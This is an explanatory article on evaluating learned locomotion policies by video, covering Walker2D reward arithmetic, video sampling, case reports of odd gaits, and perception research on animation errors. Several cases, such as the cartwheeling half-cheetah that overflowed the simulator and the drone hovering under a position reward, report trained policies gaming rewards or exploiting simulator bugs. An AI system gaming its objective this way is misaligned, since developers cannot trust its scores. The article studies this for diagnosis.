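# Judging Learned Movement by Watching Videos of It

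## Policies, rollouts and how a video of one is made

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers use this method to teach simulated bodies and real robots to walk, run and keep their balance. They define the reward but not the movement, so they do not know in advance what the movement will look like. They usually find out by recording the trained body on video and watching it. They do this during training to check whether anything has gone wrong, and they publish some of the videos with their results. The value of such a video as evidence depends on what the body had to learn and how much of its movement the recording captures.

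### A walking task and its reward

The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a free toolkit of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. One of its standard tasks, described in the foundation's *Walker2D*, is to make a flat two-legged figure walk to the right. The figure has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. A physics simulator called MuJoCo computes how it moves.

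The walker's policy is the learned rule that turns its sensor readings into commands for its joints. The readings are 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine speeds. Each command is six numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque (turning force) at each joint. The policy is usually a neural network, and it often includes some randomness. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) mostly trained networks that output the centre of a bell curve, from which the program then draws the command.

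The control interval, meaning the simulated time between two successive commands, is 0.008 seconds. After each command the walker receives

reward = 1 + (x_after − x_before) / 0.008 − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

where x is the walker's position along the ground in metres and the a's are the six commands. The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The middle term is forward speed, and the last is the control cost, a small charge for using large torques.

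A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the episode. The walker's episode lasts up to 1,000 commands, or 8 simulated seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or rollout. In a rollout, it determines the starting state by fixing the small random offset that the task adds to each of the walker's initial positions and speeds. In a training run, it also fixes which movements the program tries, so different seeds can lead to different gaits, the repeating patterns of limb movement by which a body travels. Duan and colleagues ran each candidate setting of their algorithms under five seeds for a similar reason, since one lucky run is weak evidence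 that a setting works well. Even the same seed reproduces a rollout exactly only on the same version of the simulator, according to Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, because the order of the arithmetic changes slightly between versions.

Adding up the rewards shows how little the return depends on the manner of walking. Over a full-length rollout the upright bonus comes to 1,000. In the speed terms, the position at the end of one step is the position at the start of the next, so all the intermediate positions cancel and only the total distance D remains, divided by 0.008. The control cost C can never exceed 0.006 per step, which makes 6 for the whole rollout. Hence

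return = 1,000 + 125 × D − C, with C between 0 and 6.

In one rollout, the walker keeps its torso upright and steps with each leg in turn. In another, it moves bent forward at 50 degrees (an invented figure), pushing with one leg and dragging the other.

| | Upright, alternating steps | Bent forward, one leg dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 8 seconds | 16.00 m | 16.02 m |
| Upright bonus | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
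| Forward speed, summed | 2,000.0 | 2,002.5 |
| Control cost | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Return | 2,998.5 | 2,998.5 |

Moving two centimetres farther earns enough reward to offset all the extra effort. No reward term covers posture, symmetry or which foot should land next, and a tilt of 50 degrees is within the permitted range, so the two gaits are equally good in terms of return. The task's designers made the walker by adding a second leg to a one-legged hopping figure, but nothing in the reward requires the walker to use it. Training programs often discount later rewards, so the speed terms no longer cancel exactly, but the return still includes no term for posture.

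Other standard tasks are even looser. The three-dimensional figure in Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* earns 5 points per step for staying up and 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, so it would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving as from staying up. The only condition on its posture is that the torso stay between 1 and 2 metres off the ground. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* has no posture condition. Its rollouts never end early, and the running figure earns as much for covering a metre on its back as on its feet. Duan and colleagues also noted that early in training, when the body cannot yet get far without falling, standing still or diving forward slowly can look like the best available choice.

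Many developers include posture in the reward. Genesis World's *Training a locomotion policy with RL*, a tutorial for a robotics simulator, trains the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with six reward terms. Two reward the robot for following a commanded speed and rate of turn. The others penalise vertical bouncing, departures from a target body height, abrupt changes in the policy's commands, and joint angles far from the normal standing pose. Terms like these reduce the number of odd gaits that can score well, but they don't specify the order of the footfalls. Developers also have to choose the terms' weights, which is hard to do without looking at the result.

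### From simulator state to video file

The simulator tracks the position and velocity of every body part and the forces acting on it. It updates the walker's state in physics steps of 0.002 seconds, with four steps in each control interval. To record a video, a user wraps Gymnasium's RecordVideo code around the task. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.rendering* shows that RecordVideo takes one picture at the start of the rollout and one after each command. A full rollout of the walker therefore has 4,000 physics steps but only 1,001 pictures. The video omits the states between pictures, so it may not show a foot touching the ground if the foot lifts again within the same control interval.

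MuJoCo's *Visualization* describes the two stages in which the software makes each picture. MuJoCo first lists the shapes in the scene, with their positions and surface colours, along with the lights and the camera. Graphics code then turns the list into pixels. The picture shows the body's pose but omits most of the physics, including the speeds of its joints, the torques at its hinges and the force under its feet. It also omits the policy's commands and the reward. MuJoCo can draw some of this information, for example as dots at the points of contact and arrows for the forces, but a Gymnasium user has to switch those options on.

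The camera removes more information. Gymnasium films the walker with a MuJoCo tracking camera, which aims at the body's centre of mass and smooths its own motion as it follows. The figure stays near the middle of the picture however far it travels, so the viewer has to judge its speed from the ground sliding past. Because the camera follows the centre of mass up and down as well as forwards, it can also hide part of the body's bounce. The video also loses depth, and the nearer leg hides whatever happens behind it.

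By default the picture is 480 by 480 pixels, so a tremor much smaller than a pixel will not show. RecordVideo then joins the pictures into an MP4 file, which normally loses fine detail in compression. The frame rate comes from the task's settings, or is 30 frames per second if the task gives none, so a clip (the stretch of video that a viewer is shown) may play faster or slower than the simulated movement. Some toolkits guard against this. For example, mjlab, which also runs on MuJoCo, sets the video to one frame per control interval.

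The finished video file contains no measurements. Gymnasium has a separate tool that logs the return, length and running time of each episode, but not the movement of the joints. The recorder in ManiSkill, another robot-learning toolkit, by default saves the simulator's states and the rewards alongside the video. If nobody saved such data, the video may be the only record of the rollout.

### How few rollouts get a video

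Rendering and storing pictures takes time, so training programs record only occasionally. By default, RecordVideo starts a video at every episode whose number is a perfect cube (0, 1, 8, 27 and so on), up to 1,000, and at every thousandth episode after that. The documentation's wording is "a power of 3", but the Farama Foundation's code tests for cubes. This makes 10 of the first 1,000 episodes and 19 of the first 10,000, or about one in 500.

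The spacing of the videos also matters. Four of the first ten come from the first 28 episodes, when the walker has barely begun to learn. Later, 999 episodes go unrecorded between videos, so a strange gait that appears at episode 1,100 and is gone by episode 1,900 would not appear in any video.

Users can record more. Farama Foundation's *Recording Agents*, a guide for developers, recommends recording a video every 100 to 1,000 episodes during training and every episode in the final evaluation. Its training example records 40 videos from 10,000 episodes, and its evaluation example has only four episodes. Isaac Lab's *Recording video clips during training* describes the same recorder in a robot simulator, where the user sets the clip length and the gap between clips in steps. An example script from Isaac Lab records 200 of every 1,500 steps, about 13 per cent.

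Training many bodies at once further reduces the share of movement that a viewer sees. The Genesis World tutorial trains 4,096 copies of its robot in parallel, then shows only one during evaluation. Research teams select again from clips like these when they publish.

### What a viewer may be asking

People who say that a gait "looks right" may be judging naturalness, physical plausibility or competence. Naturalness is how much a movement looks to viewers like that of a real person or animal. Physical plausibility is whether a real body with the same build could make the movement under real physics. Competence is whether the policy reliably does the intended task under the conditions it is meant for.

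The walker shows how a policy can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose that a policy gives it an even, upright stride that any viewer would call lifelike, and that it completes its 8 seconds from every starting state. The policy is natural, and it is competent at the task as Gymnasium defines it. But the simulator lets the walker's torso move only forwards and backwards, up and down, and in a forward or backward tilt, so the policy has never had to prevent a sideways fall, which a real machine of the same build could suffer. A clip filmed from the side, as one would film a flat figure, does not show the problem. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots.

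An ugly gait can mislead viewers in the other direction. In versions 2 to 4 of the walking task, the walker's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot only 0.9, a difference the developers removed in version 5. A policy trained on the older body might well limp, to rely less on the slippery right foot. Viewers would mark the limp down as unnatural, but a real body with one slippery foot could move the same way, and limping might be its most reliable way to walk. Viewers can't see friction in a video, so they could not tell a sensible limp from one caused by bad training.

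Competence is the hardest of the three to see in a clip, because it also depends on rollouts the viewer did not watch. Random offsets change each of the walker's starting positions and speeds by at most 0.005, so even a hundred clips would show it starting from nearly the same stance on the same flat ground.

A developer watches videos of a policy to decide whether to change the reward, stop a training run or try the policy on a real robot. The Farama guide recommends watching because ten seconds of video sometimes reveal problems that hours with reward plots do not. It cites no experiment to support this, but its sample printout happens to illustrate the point. The printout covers four rollouts, lasting 23, 15, 200 and 67 steps, in which a cart meant to balance a pole moves at random. The script reports a success rate of 100 per cent because it counts any return above zero as a success,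 although anyone watching the 15-step rollout would see that it failed.

A reviewer of a research paper has to decide whether the evidence supports its claims, usually from a table of returns and the clips the authors chose. The reviewer can ask for more rollouts but can seldom run them. Members of the public judge vaguer questions, such as how capable robots have become or whether to trust one nearby. They may see a single clip without being told the task, the number of attempts or the playback speed, and can then easily mistake a lifelike stride for competence.

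## What researchers have found by watching

Most of the published evidence that watching helps consists of individual cases in which someone trained a body to move, watched the result and noticed something the score did not show. Like a case report in medicine, each account describes what one team saw, usually without saying how many policies the team watched or how often the same behaviour appeared. The details of each case are still useful, because two movements that look equally wrong can have different causes and need different remedies.

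### A half-cheetah on its back

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay on the method's failures, includes a video of a half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running figure, moving forward on its back. The task was to learn to run, and the reward was the body's speed, so the half-cheetah earned as much for covering a metre on its back as on its feet. Irpan says that the policy was collecting some positive reward but does not give its return. On a plot of returns, it would probably have looked like a slow runner.

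Irpan points out that the fault is obvious only to somebody who sees the body from outside and already knows that running on one's feet works better. The learning program has neither advantage, since it works only from sensor readings and rewards. His best guess at how training led to this gait has five steps:

1. Early random movements sometimes made the body fall forward, which earned more than standing still.
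2. Training strengthened those commands until the body fell forward every time.
3. From the fallen position, a single burst of large force flipped the body over and earned a bit more.
4. Training strengthened the backflip as well.
5. The body now always ended up on its back. From there, it was probably easier for training to produce a way of moving along the ground than a way of getting up and then running.

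The video shows only the end of this sequence, so it can't confirm the guess. Videos from earlier in the same training run might do so, if anyone had recorded the right episodes.

Irpan calls the result a poor local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score much higher. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the half-cheetah slides along at 2 metres per second and earns 2 points per step, or 2,000 over 1,000 steps. A slightly different policy spends 100 of those steps trying to get up, fails, and earns 1,800. Because this return is lower, training moves away from trying to get up. A policy that got up and ran might earn 10,000, but the first small changes in that direction all reduce the reward.

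He uses the term "reward hacking" only for a clever solution that earns more reward than the behaviour the designer intended. He considers it much rarer than a poor local optimum, though he gives no counts. One of his examples of a badly specified reward comes from Popov and colleagues (2017), who trained a robot arm to stack toy bricks. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and one policy learned to tip the brick over instead of lifting it.

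The two problems need different fixes. In a poor local optimum, running already earns more reward than sliding, so the developer can keep the reward and try another seed or more varied exploration. In reward hacking, the wrong behaviour earns the most reward, and better training will only produce more of it. The developer cannot tell which has happened from a video of the half-cheetah without also knowing what return the intended gait would earn.

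### Humanoids that passed the threshold

A gait can also look wrong when the policy scores high enough to count as a success. In a 2018 post in his blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed four gaits of a simulated humanoid whose task was to travel as far and as fast as possible in one direction. All four reached a return of 6,000, the threshold for success, but none looked particularly realistic to him. His best policy scored 11,600, higher than any result he had seen reported, with what he called "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality".

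This can happen because the points for staying up and for speed don't depend on the arms, the footfalls or which way the body faces. With the weights in the current version of the task, staying up for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points. Before penalties for effort, a humanoid that also averages 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk, reaches 6,000, and one that averages about 5.3 metres per second, a run, reaches 11,600.

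Recht's students Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy had trained the policies. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, a conference paper they wrote with Recht the same year, describes the method. Each command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The program adds a random change to the weights for one rollout and subtracts the same change for another, then shifts the weights towards whichever version earned more. They averaged each reported return over 100 rollouts, so the humanoid's score of 11,600 did not come from a single lucky run. The humanoid was competent at the task as the designers had written it. Recht complained that its movement was unnatural, which led him to doubt that it was physically plausible.

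He based that doubt on the gait's odd look and on the fact that MuJoCo smooths contact forces to run fast, when contact is what makes walking on legs hard. But an odd look is not a measurement of the forces under the feet, and smoothed contact is a reason to distrust any gait learned in the simulator, including a lifelike one. He did not try the gait on a robot, so his doubt is an inference that a hardware test could have proved wrong.

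The same paper comes closest to a survey of odd gaits. Mania and colleagues ran their method on 100 random seeds for each of six tasks, while researchers usually compared methods on fewer than ten. Training succeeded on about 70 per cent of seeds, except for the two-legged 2D walker, where the figure was only 20 per cent. On the seeds where training was slow, some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion.

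The paper's main text groups the seeds by reward and does not report how many produced each gait. Recht gives a rough figure in his post, where he writes that the humanoid was slow to train on almost a quarter of seeds and that those seeds led to peculiar gaits. If a quarter of seeds behave this way, a team that runs only three has a 42 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of seeing no peculiar gaits. It could then watch every rollout and still conclude that its method produces ordinary walking.

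### A cartwheel that broke the simulator

Recht only suspected that the simulator was at fault, but in a later half-cheetah case it plainly failed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that first trains neural networks to predict how the body will move, then plans by trying out commands on those predictions. The team had a program search for good values for the learner's many settings, such as how far ahead it plans, instead of choosing them by hand.

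Some of the tuned half-cheetahs cartwheeled instead of running. They stumbled, flipped, turned the flip into a cartwheel and kept cartwheeling, gaining far more speed than running allows. The top five learners in the most successful search reached returns of about 50,000, while learners that ran typically scored about 10,000. If each point stands for one metre per second over one step, as in Gymnasium's version, the cartwheeling bodies averaged at least 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Some went so fast that the simulator stopped with a numerical overflow, meaning a number had grown too large to store. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, reproduces the warning, which reads in part "The simulation is unstable".

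There were signs of something unusual in this case, since the return was five times higher than normal and the log contained an error. But a reader with only the scores could have taken them for a breakthrough in running, while the video showed what the body was doing. The paper presents the result both as evidence that the tuning worked well, with an agent so successful that it "breaks down" the simulator, and as a bug in the half-cheetah task. Lambert and colleagues call the solution exploitative and argue that the field needs new test tasks.

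A comparison between two versions of the search supports an idea central to Irpan's guess, that an early fall can lead to a new gait. In one version, the program returned a learner to an earlier state whenever its performance dropped. This removed the half-cheetahs that stumbled, and the whole group learned to run fast. Without this rule, some of the stumbling developed into cartwheels.

By Irpan's definitions, his upside-down cheetah was stuck in a poor local optimum, since running would have earned more reward than sliding. The other cheetah's cartwheel counts as reward hacking because it earned five times as much as running, and a better learner would be more likely to find it. Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the task. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that the half-cheetah tends to turn upside down as its speed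 increases, so it gives the body's tilt more weight in the reward and ends the rollout when the tilt passes 90 degrees.

### Older cases from digital evolution

Researchers told stories like these long before reinforcement learning became the usual way to train simulated bodies. In digital evolution, a program breeds a population of candidate bodies or controllers and keeps those that score best on fitness, which plays much the same role as return in reinforcement learning. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for first-hand anecdotes, received 90, and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In at least three of the published anecdotes, someone worked out what was happening by watching the movement.

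Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. At first he scored the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times higher than before. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

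Antoine Cully and his team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. Their program grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each group. In one group, no foot ever touched the ground. The team assumed such a gait was impossible, but the program found one. The video showed the robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution, not a cheat, because the robot walked without its feet touching the ground, as required.

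The third case, from 1996, concerns a simulated robot arm that David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were training to reach points in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, the arm still reached its targets, but training took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they saw it turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which swung the whole robot round. The change had accidentally disabled the main motor, and the arm had learned to compensate with this movement, much as a walker with one slippery foot limps.

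In all three cases the researchers had already seen an anomaly in their numbers, and watching explained it. Krcah had seen a tenfold jump in score, Cully's team had got a result where they expected none, and Moriarty and Miikkulainen had seen unusually slow training. The anecdotes are weaker evidence that someone who watches without such a warning will notice a fault.

Researchers can sometimes find a flaw just by looking at the scores and checking the simulated physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even with heavy bombers. He could find no error in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics. The controller was producing forces so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which was scored as a gentle landing. The account does not mention anyone watching a landing.

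Lehman and colleagues do not say that anyone spotted the other well-known examples in the collection by eye, though it looks as though somebody must have. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gained speed by quickly twitching small body parts, because errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of fast movement. Nick Cheney's soft robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take longer time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out with enough force to send the robots vibrating across the floor. Both examples show that a simulator can reward impossible movement, but neither can count as an error caught by watching unless someone establishes how the researchers found it.

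### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report behaviour of this sort, though often in only a sentence or two. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes training a robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*. The robot was supposed to roll like a wheel without a rim. When the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, it learned a twisting, frog-like hop. It maximised its spin by rocking in place when the reward for rotation speed dominated. Adjusting the reward alone never produced proper rolling, and the robot rolled only after the team locked its outer joints at 90 degrees.

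*Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) compares two rewards for a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, fitted with one leg for hopping. One was the paper's own reward, and the other was a more ordinary one that penalised the drone for departing from a target position. Under the ordinary reward, the drone hovered at the target height and flew forward with its leg extended, never touching the ground. The paper calls this reward hacking and says that a figure "visually confirms" it. A count of ground contacts would also have confirmed it, without anyone having to judge the movement by eye.

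Researchers report milder faults as general impressions. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes that learned movements often appear overly crouched or waste energy. A crouch is easy to see, but wasted energy has to be measured. To address these faults, the paper adds reward terms based on human walking, such as one that encourages the arms to swing opposite to the legs.

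*An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) describes simulated bodies trained to play tag against one another, with no reward for moving like a person. The players often moved in unusual ways as they lunged, dodged and dived. The researchers say that some of these movements may be effective exploits of the simulator's contact model and not simply bad play. They could not tell a good trick from a simulator error by seeing the movements and knowing who won.

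Counting falls has exposed a failure that watching could easily have missed. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The team trained these policies inside neural networks that had learned to predict the robot's movement from recordings. Inside some of these learned simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When the team ran the same policies in physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even a careful viewer would have seen nothing wrong in a video made from the networks' predictions, because it would have shown the robot staying on its feet.

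### What these cases can support

A single recording can show that a policy is able to behave in a certain way. Together with the return, it can also show that the return did not distinguish that behaviour from the intended one. Recht's four humanoids are good evidence of this, because each passed the accepted threshold while looking wrong to him. Irpan's half-cheetah is weaker evidence, because he does not report its score. Accounts without a recording are weaker still. Irpan repeats several stories from other researchers, including one about a simulated hand that threw a hammer at a nail, and says he has not seen videos of any of them.

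These findings don't show how often such faults occur. People write up surprising behaviour and seldom write up ordinary walking, and Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from those sent to them. Even the 100-seed study gives no count of its odd gaits in the main text. Some papers limit their claims accordingly. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) shows twelve frames from a rollout of each of six tasks and states that they serve "only as a qualitative inspection of policy behavior".

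The cases also don't show how good people are at finding faults, because they include only the faults that someone noticed. To measure the share of faults that viewers catch, an experimenter has to put errors of known size into a movement and ask viewers whether they can see them.

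## Experiments on how well people see errors in animated movement

Many characters in films and games are animated with motion capture, in which cameras track markers on an actor's body and software then edits the recording to suit a new character or scene. This editing can introduce errors, and removing them takes animators time and computing power, so researchers in computer graphics have measured which errors viewers notice.

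### Measuring a detection threshold

A detection threshold is the size at which viewers notice an error at a chosen rate. To measure one for sliding feet, an experimenter could alter copies of a recording of a person walking so that the standing foot slides along the floor by 10, 20, 30 or 40 millimetres. Viewers watch these copies, mixed at random with unaltered ones, and say after each clip whether the foot slid. The experimenter plots the share of "yes" answers against the size of the slide, fits an S-shaped curve to the points, and finds the size at which the curve reaches the chosen rate.

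The untouched clips show how readily each viewer says "yes". Here are invented results for two viewers:

| Slide added | Cautious viewer says "yes" | Eager viewer says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% |
| 10 mm | 23% | 64% |
| 20 mm | 45% | 83% |
| 30 mm | 69% | 93% |
| 40 mm | 86% | 97% |

If the threshold is the slide at which a viewer says "yes" half the time, it is about 22 millimetres for the cautious viewer and 4 for the eager one. The eager viewer seems to have much sharper eyes, but also reports a slide in 40 per cent of the clips that have none. These wrong reports are false alarms. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of human motion with different geometric models*, used a measure of sensitivity that takes them into account:

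sensitivity = ½ × [ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(F / (1 − F))]

H is the hit rate, the share of real errors that the viewer reports. F is the false-alarm rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Guessing gives a sensitivity of 0, and a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent correct answers from someone who favours neither "yes" nor "no". For the 20-millimetre slide the calculation is

cautious viewer: ½ × (−0.20 + 2.20) = 1.0

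eager viewer: ½ × (1.59 + 0.41) = 1.0

The two viewers see equally well. With the threshold set at a sensitivity of 1, it is 20 millimetres for both.

False alarms also matter to anyone who acts on viewers' answers. Suppose a developer has 100 clips to check, 10 of which contain a 20-millimetre slide. The eager viewer would flag about 8 of the faulty clips but also 36 faultless ones, so fewer than one in five flagged clips would be faulty. The cautious viewer would flag only 9 faultless clips but would miss more than half of the faulty ones.

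Many experimenters instead use a forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one of the clips shown, such as the one that contains the error. Being quick to say "yes" then gives no advantage. With two clips, guessing is right half the time, so experimenters often set the threshold at 75 per cent correct, midway between guessing and a perfect score. A program can also adjust the size of the error during the test, making it smaller after right answers and larger after wrong ones, so that most trials fall near the threshold.

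### Sliding feet, jumps and pushes

Feet slide in edited animation when software changes a character's path or proportions without adjusting its steps to match. *Perceptual evaluation of footskate cleanup* (Pražák, Hoyet and O'Sullivan, 2011) found that viewers noticed slides of less than 21 millimetres in most conditions. Viewers also always preferred corrected clips to sliding ones, however large the correction.

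The same study compared two ways of correcting the slide. The simpler one lengthened the character's limbs so that the foot could stay in place, and the more complex one recalculated the joint angles and smoothed the resulting path. Viewers preferred the first method, although real limbs can't lengthen during a stride. It made the movement look more natural but no more physically plausible, because it replaced an error that people notice with one that they mostly don't.

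*Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* describes an experiment on clips with graded amounts of slipping, and reports that simple camera movement may also raise the threshold for noticing slipping enough to hide it. Hodgins and colleagues noticed informally that their animated runner looked more natural when the camera moved at a constant speed, and jerky when the camera exactly matched the accelerations of the runner's centre of mass. Simulator videos often use a camera that follows the centre of mass, so the filming may partly explain what viewers dislike in a learned gait or fail to notice.

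Jumps allow a stricter test of whether people can see a breach of physical law. While a jumper is in the air, gravity is the only sizeable force on the body, so the centre of mass must keep the same horizontal speed and its vertical velocity must change at the steady rate set by gravity. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps and tested whether people could detect them. They could, but they noticed errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. One error can therefore be easier to notice than another of the same physical size, and Reitsma and Pollard proposed a measure of error based on what people notice.

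People may see that a movement through the air looks wrong without understanding why. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, gave people written questions about a thrown ball, and up to half of them believed that it would keep accelerating after it left the hand. Reitsma and Pollard's viewers found extra acceleration in mid-air the easier kind of error to see, although someone with that belief might be expected to accept it. The two results are compatible, because one concerns beliefs about a ball and the other concerns the sight of a human body. They suggest that viewers' reports that a movement looks wrong are more trustworthy than their explanations of what is wrong with it.

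In a push or a throw, each part of the scene can look right even when the parts don't match. Hoyet, McDonnell and O'Sullivan (2012), in *Push it real*, studied how realistic people found physical contact between two virtual characters when the reaction came at the wrong time, with the wrong force or at the wrong angle. *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* describes a similar manipulation, in which the experimenters changed the speed of a ball as it left the hand but not the thrower's movement or the angle of release. A viewer can spot such an error only by relating a movement to its effect. Similarly, someone watching a clip of a robot recovering from a shove has to judge whether the stagger suits the force of the shove.

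Playback can introduce faults. An animated character looks jerky if it is shown in too few new poses per second. *Smooth Movers* (McDonnell, Newell and O'Sullivan, 2007) measured how many updates per second a character needs to look acceptably smooth. The number depended on the complexity of the movement and the number of characters in the group, and slower or gentler movements generally needed fewer updates. A frame rate that shows a slow walk smoothly may therefore make a sprint look jerky, and a viewer could easily blame the policy. Too low a rate can also make a fast, repeated movement look like a slower one.

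### How attention changes the threshold

A threshold also depends on what the viewer is doing. Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne (2004), in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, showed people an arm made of two straight links, as if seen from above on a table, and changed the length of the links as the arm moved. Some viewers only had to watch for the change, while others also had to count how often the hand, or a small separate object, reversed direction.

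| What the viewer did | Change in the arm | Time taken by the change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched for a predictable change | Longer, then back | 0.5 s | 2.7% |
| Watched for an unpredictable change | Longer, then back | About 0.5 s | 5.6% |
| Counted the hand's reversals | Longer or shorter | About 0.5 s | 10.5% |
| Counted the hand's reversals | Longer | 4 s | 6.9% |
| Counted the hand's reversals | Shorter | 4 s | 19.7% |
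| Counted a separate object's reversals | Longer | 4 s | 17.6% |
| Counted a separate object's reversals | Shorter | 4 s | 23.3% |

With full attention and a predictable change, people did about as well as they do when comparing two lines on paper, where the threshold is 2.9 per cent. Counting made them much less sensitive, even when they were counting the movements of the same arm. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because both used unpredictable changes that took about the same time. The threshold nearly doubles between those rows, although the questions differed slightly. The first of these groups picked the clip that contained a change, while the second said whether the arm had grown or shrunk.

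The difference between growing and shrinking held up when Harrison and colleagues added another 34 viewers. The thresholds for all 46 were 8.0 per cent for growing and 18.4 per cent for shrinking. Their explanation is that a growing object attracts attention and a shrinking one does not. They compare the result with the well-known experiment in which people busy following other movements failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Apart from the repetition with 34 more viewers, each experiment had only 7 to 14 viewers per group, and the stimulus was far simpler than a whole body. Harrison and colleagues suspect that length changes would be even harder to see on a fully drawn character, because the ends of its limbs are less distinct.

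The links of a simulated walker are rigid, so a developer won't see them stretch, but the effect of attention probably carries over to other faults. Someone who watches a rollout to count the robot's falls, or to see whether it reaches its target, has a competing task much like counting reversals, and could miss a fault in the arms that would be plain to anyone looking for it. Watching the clip again while attending to one limb at a time would come closer to the conditions in which Harrison's viewers noticed changes of 3 per cent.

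### How the drawing of the body affects judgement

In the classic experiments that Hodgins and colleagues review, viewers saw only 10 or 12 points of light attached to a person's joints, yet had a strong impression of someone walking or running. They could recognise friends, and could often tell men from women after about two seconds. But recognising a walk is easier than noticing a slight error in it, so a plain figure might be enough for recognising a walk but not for noticing errors.

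Hodgins and colleagues tested this with a simulated human runner. They drew it either as a stick figure or as a solid body built from polygons, with recognisable head, trunk and limbs. Students watched pairs of four-second clips and said whether the movements were the same or different. Both clips in a pair used the same kind of body, and the movement differed in half the pairs. In separate experiments with 26, 24 and 26 students, the team exaggerated trunk twist by up to ten times, increased arm swing by up to half, or added a wobble of up to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) to the waist, shoulders and neck.

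In all three experiments, the students were more sensitive on average with the solid body than with the stick figure. The difference, in the units of the formula above, was 0.43 for the trunk, 0.41 for the arms and 0.74 for the wobble. Someone who would get 73 per cent right with the stick figure would get about 81 per cent right with the solid body at either of the two smaller differences, and about 85 per cent at the largest.

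Results varied a good deal between individuals. In the trunk experiment the standard deviation of the gain was 0.77, so if the gains followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the students did better with the stick figure. The students were poor judges of their own performance, and several felt certain they had scored higher with the stick figure when they had scored lower. When the researchers took the test, they got nearly every answer right with both bodies, which they attributed to their familiarity with the movements. A developer who has watched the same simulated robot for months may have a similar advantage.

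Hodgins and colleagues point out that more detail may not always help, since loose clothing could hide an arm and some other alteration might show up better on a stick figure. Their firmer conclusion is that comparing a movement on a stick figure with another movement on a fuller body may be meaningless, because viewers are not equally sensitive to both. The same problem affects comparisons between learned policies. If one research team publishes a gait on a bare test figure and another publishes a gait on a detailed robot model, viewers may find more faults in the second because they can see them better.

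Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, showed viewers the same airborne motions on several types of character. Larger errors were easier to see on all of them, but viewers noticed some kinds of error more readily on the more human-like characters, possibly because a human-like figure visibly prepares for a jump, which gives viewers information before it leaves the ground. The researchers found no evidence that viewers were noticing a mismatch between the preparation and the jump.

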